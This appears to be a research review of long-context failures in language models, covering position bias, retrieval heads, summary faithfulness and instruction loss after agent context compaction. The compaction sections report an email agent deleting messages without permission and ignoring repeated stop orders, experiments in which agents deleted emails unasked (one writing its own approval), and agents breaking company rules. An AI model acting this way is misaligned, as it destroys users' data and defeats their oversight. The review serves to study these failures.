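Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the U-shape arises because models adapt to what their training requires. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from random weights on lists of 64 nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order. The other was to repeat only the last one to seven items, so items near the end came up more often.

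When trained only on the whole-list task, all three models recalled nearly everything and tended to begin with the first items. When trained on the recent-items task, they recalled items toward the end better. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped recall curve for the whole list, while the Llama model still recalled almost every item but started from either end. A similar pattern appeared when the models had to fill in missing stretches of a sequence, though Llama's U was again much smaller.

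The team also trained T5, whose encoder can attend to text in both directions, and it showed no preference for the start, whereas a recurrent network, which reads in order, favored the start. In GPT-2, disrupting the layers with a strong attention sink at the first token removed the advantage of the first items and lowered recall across the list, but had no significant effect on the task with recent items.

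Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the effect arises from these demands "rather than from true information loss". Their best evidence is that the same architecture could recall all 64 items when trained only to do that, so the list didn't exceed its capacity. But they didn't test what the hidden states contained after training on both tasks. Those models may have learned to store middle items less well, which would still be a loss of information. Recall of 64 nouns is also weak evidence about the capacity needed for a long document.

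Experiments by Wu and colleagues on small models support the view that architecture and training both contribute to missing the middle. Each input had eight labeled items, and the model had to find the label that matched a query. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper models favored the start more strongly, but there was no U-shape, in which both ends are favored over the middle. The U-shape appeared only when the right item was more often first or last in the training data and the model had positional encodings. However, these models had no residual connections, which are one of the mechanisms that could favor the end even without a bias in the data.

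### Finding the passage without using it

A model could also identify the right passage and still give the wrong answer. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, looked for this in three open models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used the two tasks from the original 2023 study. One gave the model 30 documents, and the other gave it 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers and required it to return the value for a given key. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict from the last token's state which document or pair held the answer.

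On the identifier task, the best probe found the right pair almost every time, even when the model's answer was wrong. On the document task, the best probe beat the model's accuracy at every position. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

The name overstates the result, because the probe identifies only where the answer is. A state can encode "pair 47" without containing the 128-bit value in that pair, which the model still has to retrieve. The probe's task is also easier, since it chooses among 30 or 100 positions while the model has to write the answer.

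The probe located targets in the middle of the input only at later layers. In tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model also answered less accurately when the target was in a position that the probe located late. This may be because finding the passage late leaves the model fewer layers to copy the answer, but nobody tested this by changing when the location became available. On the document task, the probe's accuracy for middle targets also fell again after its peak. Part of the location signal may therefore fade before the model answers, which would be a loss at the last token rather than at the source.

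The effect of reasoning before answering is further evidence that the source information survives. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's performance depended less on where information appeared in the input when its thinking mode was on. The reasoning comes after the documents and can't change their cache entries, so if the model recovers a missed fact by reasoning, the cache must already have contained it. Extra reasoning gives the model more chances to find and compare passages.

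Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which thinking helped. In 38.4% of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had not picked out the most relevant one. The errors on the remaining 33.9% had no clear cause. Most of the errors with a known cause look like failures to choose between passages, but the comparison can't rule out missing details as a cause of the others.

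### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about facts that don't fit their surroundings, repeated facts and models without training.

| Explanation | Surprising detail in the middle | Second copy in the middle | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossy summaries | Disappears first if summaries keep the main theme | Helps if it adds the missing detail to a summary | No U-shape due to learned summaries |
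| Architecture | No special disadvantage | Helps less than a copy at the end | U-shaped influence |
| Training demands | Depends on what training rewarded | Helps less than a copy where training rewarded recall | No U-shape |
| Unused information | May be easy to locate but still missing from the answer | Helps if it makes the passage easier to find | No clear prediction |

Chowdhury tested the last column, and the measurements support the architectural account, but only for influence. Zhang and colleagues tested repetition with their math problems. The table below gives accuracy for inputs of 8,000 tokens. The filler text consisted of solved problems for Qwen 2.5-7B and unanswered problems for the other models.

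| Model | Once in the middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 4% | 4% | 94% | 90% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 22% | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 40% | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 44% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 84% | 98% | 98% |

A copy of the problem at the end restored accuracy in every model, which fits both the architectural and training accounts. But a model that can't identify which problem to solve would also tend to answer the last one. Kimi k2.5 also gained a lot from a second copy in the middle, which is hard to attribute to position because both copies were in the unfavorable region. Repetition may have marked the problem as the one to solve. All four explanations allow for some benefit from repetition, so these results don't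 separate them well.

The clearest test of whether surprising details get lost comes from models trained to use gist tokens, which tended to lose a sentence about an unfamiliar person when compression was heavy. None of the studies of ordinary models discussed here varied how well a fact in the middle fit its surroundings. The closest evidence comes from comparing different kinds of filler text. A math problem stands out among encyclopedia and news articles, and three of the five older models in Zhang and colleagues' study lost at most 4 points in the middle of such text at any length. The same models often did much worse when the problem was among similar ones. A lossy summary that kept only the main theme would produce the opposite pattern. However, a question may stand out more than an unusual fact would, and Qwen 2.5-7B lost 30 points in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text.

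Lossy summaries are therefore the least supported of the four explanations for the U-shape. Architecture seems to make a model favor some positions in the input from the start, and training affects how far the model overcomes this bias. Many of the remaining errors probably occur because the model fails to select or retrieve the right passage.

None of these studies measured how changing the states at summary positions affects the U-shape. Researchers could do so by repeating the 20-document test and blocking the answer from attending either to the words of the useful document or to the punctuation after them. If lossy summaries cause the problem, models should depend more on the punctuation when the document is in the middle, and their errors should involve details that the punctuation states don't contain. If the U-shape stayed the same when the model could read only the source words, something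 other than those summaries would be causing it.

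## What models read when they answer from a document

When a model answers a question about a document, some of its attention heads attend to the words that contain the answer. If researchers disable those heads, the model misses facts it would otherwise have got right, or makes up false ones. This is the strongest evidence for the direct route in long inputs. A relay is still possible, because most of the experiments don't distinguish between a head reading the words themselves and a head reading information that has collected at a nearby token.

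### Heads that copy from the source

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks about it. This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied position bias. One needle was that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

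A head counts as copying a token if the input token that gets most of its attention lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is then

score = (needle tokens the head copies) / (tokens in the needle)

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The team averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold in the models they tested, which came from four families.

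Attention patterns can mislead, so the team also masked the retrieval heads. With the top 20 masked, a version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 on the test, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. Without its top retrieval heads, the model still wrote fluently, but it recommended going to the beach. As the team masked more retrieval heads, models first left out part of the needle, such as the sandwich, and later invented whole answers. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink. Models also made a third kind of error without any masking, when the retrieval heads were active but copied from the wrong passage.

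These heads also matter outside this artificial test. In Mistral-7B, masking 50 retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2%, and masking 100 lowered them by 23.1%. Masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads also damaged step-by-step reasoning. In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 meters. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model misread the number of sprints and answered 360.

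Wu and colleagues report that masking had little effect when the model answered without reasoning, and they suggest that it was then relying on its own knowledge. That is plausible for MMLU, an academic quiz, but it doesn't explain the math results well. Without reasoning, the model solved under 3% of the math problems even with no heads masked, so masking could hardly lower the score.

A fixed list of heads also misses much of the copying. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying at a typical step, but 238 copied at some point. Masking the heads that were copying at each step hurt performance much more than masking the same number from a fixed list of top heads. The comparison favors the changing set, because the team chose those heads by checking which ones were attending to the token the model was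 about to write.

### Heads that answer in other words

Suppose a text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The museum is in Helsinki, so the answer is Yuki. A head might attend mostly to "Kiasma" while adding information that favors "Yuki". This would not count as copying under the copying test, because the head attends to a different token from the one the model writes. On NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions, the best head's copying score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary needle test.

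Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measured what each head adds to the answer instead. Let a(j) be the head's attention weight on source token j, v(j) the value vector there, W the matrix that produces the head's output, and u the vector that the model uses to score the correct answer. The contribution of token j through that head is

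c(j) = a(j) · (u · W v(j))

The method sums c(j) over the needle and subtracts the average total for an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. In the paper's worked example, with made-up numbers, a head gives "Kiasma" only 8% of its attention, but this raises the score for "Yuki" by 1.3. The whole needle contributes 4.7, and an equally long stretch of other text contributes 0.23.

The team then disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average, so that their attention no longer depended on what the model was looking for. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 of the 1,152 heads had these effects:

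| Test | All heads working | Top 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa (overlap with the right answer) | 0.401 | 0.000 |
| MuSiQue (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.20 |

MuSiQue questions combine facts from several paragraphs. BABILong questions involve tracking an object through a story, such as working out that a football is in the kitchen because Daniel picked it up and then went there. Disabling 50 random heads changed each of the three scores by less than 0.05. With the 50 best copying heads disabled, the NoLiMa score was 0.292.

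In Gema and colleagues' controls, disabling the heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts close to normal, so the heads aren't needed for everything. A score based on attention alone also found important heads, but disabling those left the NoLiMa score at 0.148, so measuring the contribution helped in this model. In Gemma-3-27B, though, the attention-only score found the more important heads once the team disabled 20 or more.

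Another control tested whether disabling any head that favors the right answer would lower that answer's score. The team disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as favoring the answer based on text outside the needle, and performance barely changed. But a head can also get a negative score by disfavoring the answer based on text inside the needle, so this control is less conclusive than it seems.

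The results on the other five models were mixed. Across all six models and two downstream benchmarks, the new method found the set of heads that did the most damage when disabled in six of 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, the copying heads mattered more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, disabling the copying heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while disabling the heads chosen by contribution lowered it in all six. Answering questions about long documents probably requires both kinds of head, in proportions that vary by model and task.

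### Source words or summary positions

Copying heads are good evidence for the direct route, because the test requires them to attend to the source token itself. The other heads are harder to interpret. Nothing about a museum implies the name Yuki, so if a head gets "Yuki" from the state at "Kiasma", an earlier layer must have moved the name there, making "Kiasma" a summary position for it. Alternatively, the head could read the name from the "Yuki" token itself, once other heads have identified which character the question is about.

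The published scores can't distinguish these cases because they sum the contributions of every token in the needle, including any punctuation. The formula gives each token its own value, so researchers could report the contributions of the name, the museum and the period separately. They would also need to look beyond the needle, because the method subtracts anything a head reads from later text and could miss a summary stored there.

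The ablations don't settle the question either, because they block everything a head reads. Gema and colleagues describe in their appendix how they replace the queries at every token position. If those positions include the document's tokens, the ablation also changes how these heads move information while the model reads the document, and part of the damage could come from poorer summaries.

The two kinds of reading are easier to separate within a single word. Models often split a word such as "windowpane" into pieces ("window", "p" and "ane"). In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads copy text piece by piece, while others attend to the last piece of a word, which gathers information about the whole word. When they disabled 32 heads of the first kind in Llama-2-7B, the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to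 copy, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Disabling the second kind damaged translation and the choice of synonyms but not exact copying. So the last piece of a word works like a very small summary position, and reading from it preserves meaning better than wording. These experiments don't show that the same holds for a clause or a paragraph.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, come closest to separating reliance on a source from reliance on a record of it. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count records scattered through about 10,000 tokens of text. When the models answered immediately, certain attention heads spread their attention over all the records. Disabling those heads only at the answer position changed the count by an average of 54.5% in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, while disabling random heads in the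 same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. The heads still worked normally while the models read the text, so worse summaries formed during reading can't explain the change.

Even here, the heads could have been reading summaries within the records. A probe could estimate how many records had appeared so far from the state at the end of each record. But when the team shifted the state at the last record along the probe's direction, the answer didn't reliably move up or down, so they had no evidence that the models use this running count.

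When the models reasoned before answering, they did much better and used the source differently. They listed the records one at a time, and certain attention heads retrieved each new item from the text. Disabling those heads raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Once the list was complete, the models no longer needed the text. Wiping the states of the original records left accuracy unchanged, at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, while wiping the list reduced it to 1% and 15%.

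The models used the direct route to make the list, then answered from the list. If the list left out a record, the count would too, even though the record was still in the input. The list was still a good summary for this purpose because the models wrote it after they knew the question. Across 12 comparisons between models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 points.

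### Position effects in document summaries

Asking for a summary is a harder test of reading than asking for one fact, because the model has to choose what to include. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models summarize the middle of their input less faithfully. The tests used six datasets, most with five documents or sections per input and one with 100. The models included GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models.

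A separate model, MiniCheck, scored how well each document supported each summary sentence. The team credited each sentence to the document that supported it best, then compared faithfulness across document positions. On four of the six datasets, most models were less faithful to documents in the middle than to those at either end. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team tested only on the 100-document dataset, was most faithful to documents in the middle. The method handles invented sentences poorly, because they have no real source but still count against whichever document they most resemble.

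The team then had GPT-4o summarize the same documents arranged in different orders. The table shows faithfulness scores, in percent, when the most important documents came first, in the middle or last.

| Dataset | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
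| SummHay (100 documents) | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The paper's abstract says that models are less faithful when important documents are in the middle. But putting them there was the worst order on only two of the five datasets, and on one of those by a single point. The largest effect was an advantage for material at the end of very long inputs.

Wan and colleagues also added documents one at a time. On the scientific papers, faithfulness fell at first, then rose once the input was long enough. They suggest that the models had started focusing on the end. The scoring may also have contributed to the rise, since each sentence keeps its highest score across all the documents, which an extra document can raise but not lower.

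Telling GPT-4o to focus on the beginning or end of the input helped somewhat with those parts, but telling it to focus on the middle worked less consistently. Three more elaborate methods did worse than a plain prompt on every dataset: merging separate summaries of each document, combining summaries made from every possible order of the documents, and updating a running summary as each document arrived.

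The model sees only its current written summary and the next document, so the summary is its only source of information about earlier documents. The model tended either to keep the summary it had or to replace it with the new material, so the final version often covered the first or last document and little in between. This is direct behavioral evidence that repeated summarizing can lose the middle of a text, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens inside a model that can see all the documents.

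### Errors near the end of a long summary

Summaries can also become less faithful to the source toward the end. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into small factual claims and scored how well the source supported them. In long summaries of 8,000-token documents, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Mistral-7B was an exception, with little or no decline at most lengths.

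The decline is unlikely to come from losing information while reading a long document, because in short summaries it was about as large for 1,000-token documents as for 8,000-token ones. Human-written summaries dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline isn't just a feature of summaries in general. Yang and colleagues found that attention in Llama shifted toward the summary's own text by the final sentence, while in Mistral it stayed about level. The shift in Llama fits the idea that a model drifts away from its source as it writes, but it is only a correlation. The scoring may also exaggerate the decline, because it checks each claim against one piece of the source at a time and could mark down a closing sentence that correctly combines several.

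Dividing the document into parts, summarizing each and merging the results helped most, raising the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 on 7,000-token documents. In the other study, a similar method made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful. The studies used different models and scoring methods, so their results may not conflict. The method could also reduce one problem while worsening another, because each short summary stays close to its source but the final step uses only those summaries.

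A model's own earlier text can cause errors in conversations as well. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for code that used one method of analyzing data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed from its context. Across four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. A lossy summary can therefore help when the details it drops are mistakes or distractions. However, 36.4% of the later requests in these conversations didn't depend on earlier messages, so the result is weak evidence about documents in which a single clause matters.

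### Illustration: a contract with an exception

The following example is invented. A long supply contract contains these two clauses, many pages apart:

- Clause 4: The buyer may cancel any order on 30 days' notice.
- Clause 31: Once production has begun, the buyer may not cancel an order for goods made to its own design.

The buyer has ordered pump housings made to its own design, and production began last week. Clause 31 prevents the buyer from canceling the order.

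A digest written before anyone asked this might say, "The buyer may cancel orders on 30 days' notice, with special terms for custom goods." That is accurate and enough to answer a question about standard goods. But clause 31 of a second contract might let the buyer cancel a custom order for a fee. The same digest would fit both contracts, even though the answer is no under the first and yes under the second. The digest is therefore lossy for this question, and a model with only the digest can only guess or ask for the original.

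A model with the full contract can also get this wrong. Clause 4 closely matches a question about canceling an order, but clause 31 helps only if the model connects "pump housings" with "goods made to its own design". If its retrieval heads pick out only clause 4, it will answer "Yes, with 30 days' notice", which is also the most likely wrong answer from the digest. Asking the model to quote every clause that limits cancellation can help show why. If it can quote clause 31, the words were available and the model failed to select or apply them.

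Automatic checks could miss this error. If a summary says that the buyer may cancel any order on 30 days' notice, clause 4 fully supports that sentence. A score based on the strongest support from any section, like the one in the position study, would rate the sentence as faithful despite the later section that overrides it. Such scores probably undercount the mistakes that a lossy digest is most likely to cause.

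### Which errors a summary bottleneck could explain

A bottleneck is a natural explanation when a model's answer gets the topic right but loses an exception, an amount or the link between a name and a fact. If the model has only a digest that omits the detail, the omission explains the error. If the full document is still in the input, the model may have relied on an internal summary or failed to go back to the right passage. Experiments give more support to the second explanation.

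A model can fail even when its retrieval heads find the right passage. *DySCO* (2026) describes a task in which models follow a path through a list of connections, in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. As the input grew, accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%, yet at most steps the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%. The total attention to that connection had shrunk, and the paper attributes the errors to this dilution.

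Invented details often have nothing to do with the length of the source. In *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summaries made mostly from passages of under 400 words, some models hallucinated more on the shorter passages, often by adding information from outside the source. A model might lose a detail and fill the gap with a guess, but hallucinations on such short passages can be explained without assuming a bottleneck.

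The evidence on errors in long summaries is still behavioral. None of these studies traced a false sentence in a document summary back to the states the model read while writing it.

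## Instructions lost when an agent's history is replaced by a summary

After compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary, the agent can't follow an instruction that is missing from both the summary and its latest messages, unless it can reopen a log of that history. A model that misreads a clause in a long contract can still go back and reread it. Written summaries also allow cleaner experiments than hidden states do, because researchers can read a summary, check whether it contains an instruction, and put a missing instruction back to see whether the agent's behavior changes.

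### How compaction works

Pi is open-source software for running coding agents, and its developers explain their method in Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026). Before any compaction, each request to the model contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), descriptions of the tools, and the whole conversation, including every tool result. Compaction then takes four steps:

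1. After each turn, the software checks the length of the history. Compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ α · L, where ℓ(H) is the length in tokens, L is the most the model can accept, and α is a fraction. It is usually 0.90 to 0.95, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. The software holds back about 20,000 recent tokens and sends everything older to a model in a separate request. That request asks for a summary under fixed headings, such as the goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions and next steps.
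3. The summary replaces the older messages. The system prompt and tool descriptions stay in front of it, and the recent messages follow it word for word.
4. The user's next message goes at the end, and the agent carries on from there.

The text of the recent messages is unchanged, but the model has to recompute their cached states, starting from the summary. If a comma in a recent message held a summary representation of older text, that representation is lost too. Unlike a MEMENTO note, the summary passes on only its text.

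An agent may not know that a summary has left out a rule, in which case it has little reason to look for it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, note that Pi tells the agent that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation, but not which kinds of content are missing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the agent more guidance, including where to find the full transcript. Pi also doesn't show the agent's reasoning to the summarizing model, so a decision that appears only there can't be copied into the summary.

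### The email incident

The best-known case involves Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, who in February 2026 was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. Ahmed (2026) reported in the Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox before giving it a real one. The agent then began deleting emails without permission, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it to stop it.

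Willison (2026) reproduces posts by Yue, who had asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept running commands.

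This is one user's account, and the summary itself isn't public. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete them. Yue also told another user that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and that she didn't yet know whether she had missed one. Compaction explains how the agent could have lost the first instruction, but not why three new orders to stop had no effect.

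### The inbox experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Pi's summary prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The mailbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and compaction began at 100,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The deletion tool required no separate approval, so this instruction was the only safeguard against early deletion.

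The team ran the agent up to compaction 20 times, then continued each run in five separate sessions, each with a different message, such as "Keep going". None of the messages authorized deletion. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and omitted it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%), but in only 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The five sessions from each run share one summary, so the effective sample is only 15 summaries without the rule and five with it.

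A second test provides stronger evidence. The team continued from the same summaries and mailboxes, and the only change was to repeat the rule in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing rule must have caused many of the original deletions.

Losing the rule can't explain the remaining 13 sessions, since the agent had just read it. In one of these sessions, the agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary may still have contributed. In an example from the paper, the summary left out the rule and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so repeating the rule would give the agent two conflicting instructions. The agent may also have had some tendency to break the rule from the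 start. If it had a 14% chance of doing so per run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no deletions in the 20 runs before compaction.

The summary was lossy for the question "May I delete this now?" because a conversation with a user who wanted the emails deleted at once could have produced the same summary.

### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues call such instructions side constraints. They govern how an agent does a task and stay in force for later turns, but removing them leaves the main goal unchanged. The team wrote 15, including "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and added each to the user's first message in 50 long histories of three kinds. The table shows how often the compacted text still contained the constraint. GPT-5.4 made these judgments, and a human annotator agreed with it on all 50 summaries checked. Under the Anthropic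 prompt, the summary should cover the state of the task, next steps and lessons learned, while Pi's prompt has a section for constraints.

| Summarizing model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
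| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure is 17% retention on average. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. One keeps only the last five turns, so it was bound to lose a rule given in the first. The open-weight models in the table average 9% and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%, though it was tested on fewer, longer histories. The 17% therefore depends heavily on which methods the team chose, and it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because the team tested none of them.

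Using a better model doesn't necessarily prevent a summary from losing instructions. Salle and colleagues found that instructions about how to work and what not to do were lost from summaries of real coding sessions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

The chat results probably overstate the loss. Each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens. Although the constraint began with "For the rest of this session", a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as expired. In the research histories, which are more natural, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules when prompted to include them.

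Retention fell as histories grew, and was about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. The next table shows retention by the rule's position for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt.

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the history | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| End | 81% | 80% |

The summaries were about 600 tokens long in both cases, so a longer history meant fitting more material into the same space. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because rules at the end did not benefit from a shorter history. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary, which comes last. Unlike in the lost-in-the-middle tests, the worst place for a rule was the start, which is where users tend to state their rules.

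When the user hadn't said how long the rule applied, calling it an important constraint raised retention in tool-use histories from 24% to 38% with this prompt. Repeating the rule also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions.

The team also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports and feature requests, along with records of agents working on those tasks. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, but the effect on behavior was modest. After compaction, the model chose the option that respected the constraint in 80 to 86% of test questions, compared with 93 to 98% when the constraint was repeated. Many of these constraints probably require what a competent programmer would do anyway.

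### From a lost rule to a broken one

To measure how much a lost rule changes behavior, Wang and colleagues gave a model a request with two possible responses, one of which broke the rule. A model that has never seen the rule will still pick the right response some of the time, so they corrected for this with a score called effective retention:

ER = (c_compacted − c_no rule) / (c_restated − c_no rule)

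Each c is the share of responses that follow the rule. The first uses the compacted history, the second uses a full history that never contained the rule, and the third uses a compacted history with the rule added just before the question. A score of 1 means that compaction did no harm, and 0 means that the rule might as well not have existed. For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt in the tool-use setting, the three values were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so

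ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 0.28.

Compaction accounts for only part of the shortfall. With the complete history, including the rule, the model followed the rule in only 65.1% of cases. Substituting 65.1 for 60.7 in the formula gives 0.36. A rule at the start of 100,000 tokens therefore had limited influence even when the model could attend to its exact words.

This result could depend on the multiple-choice format, so the team repeated the test with six rules and let the model write its own response or call a tool.

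| What the model had to work from | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Compacted history | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Compacted history, rule restated | 97.0% | 99.7% |

Compaction lowered compliance by about 17 points in the multiple-choice test and 42 points in free responses. The multiple-choice test understated the harm, at least for these six rules. The free-response figures exclude cases the judge couldn't classify.

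Two smaller models did better with the summary than with the full history. In the tool-use histories, Qwen3-30B followed the rules in 44.5% of multiple-choice questions when it hadn't seen the rules and in 45.7% with the full history, so the rules had almost no effect. After compaction by gpt-oss-120b, it followed them in 59.8%. Gemma-4-E4B also improved somewhat. Even a summary that usually drops the rule can be more useful than the full history if the model doesn't use the rule when it is there.

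*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) describes a similar weakening without compaction. As a conversation grows, models increasingly break prohibitions but continue to meet requirements to do something. The paper attributes this mainly to a prohibition from an early turn having to compete for attention with everything that follows. Requirements might also persist because the model's own replies keep providing examples of them, which doesn't happen with prohibitions. A study of compaction therefore needs a comparison with an equally long but complete history.

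### Company rules and trained norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) includes such a comparison. Each test session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does routine work before receiving a request that it can't fulfill without breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the main result doesn't depend on an AI judge. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which each model broke the rule, from 27 sessions per cell.

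| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

After compaction, violations across the seven models rose from 0% to 30% of sessions. When the models had never seen the rules, they broke them in 47% of sessions, so the equivalent of effective retention is (47 − 30) / 47, or 0.36. Chen points out that DeepSeek broke the rules more often after compaction (16 sessions) than when it had never seen them (10 sessions), but this difference could easily be chance.

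An AI judge then checked whether the rule was still present in 405 compacted histories from five of the models. Some of these histories came from runs that included text planted to get the rule dropped. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. In a smaller check of 81 cases with three judges, the figures were 0% and 40%.

These comparisons alone can't show that the missing rule caused the violations, since a summary that drops a rule may be worse in other ways. In a test of GLM-5.1, the model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary, so for this model the omission was the cause. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when given the full history, so length wasn't the problem. But that history was only 5,900 tokens, and the result might be different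 at 100,000.

Five of the nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 points on average. The other four matched norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. A model can refuse to reveal the number even if the summary omits the rule, but training doesn't teach it that a particular company limits purchases to $100. The gap therefore shows only that losing the safety rules matters less, not that summaries preserve them better. A test that used only familiar safety norms could miss most of the problem.

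Chen also varied where the company rules appeared. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. It had no effect when the rule was in the system message, but only because the software kept that message intact instead of summarizing it.

### Who writes the summary

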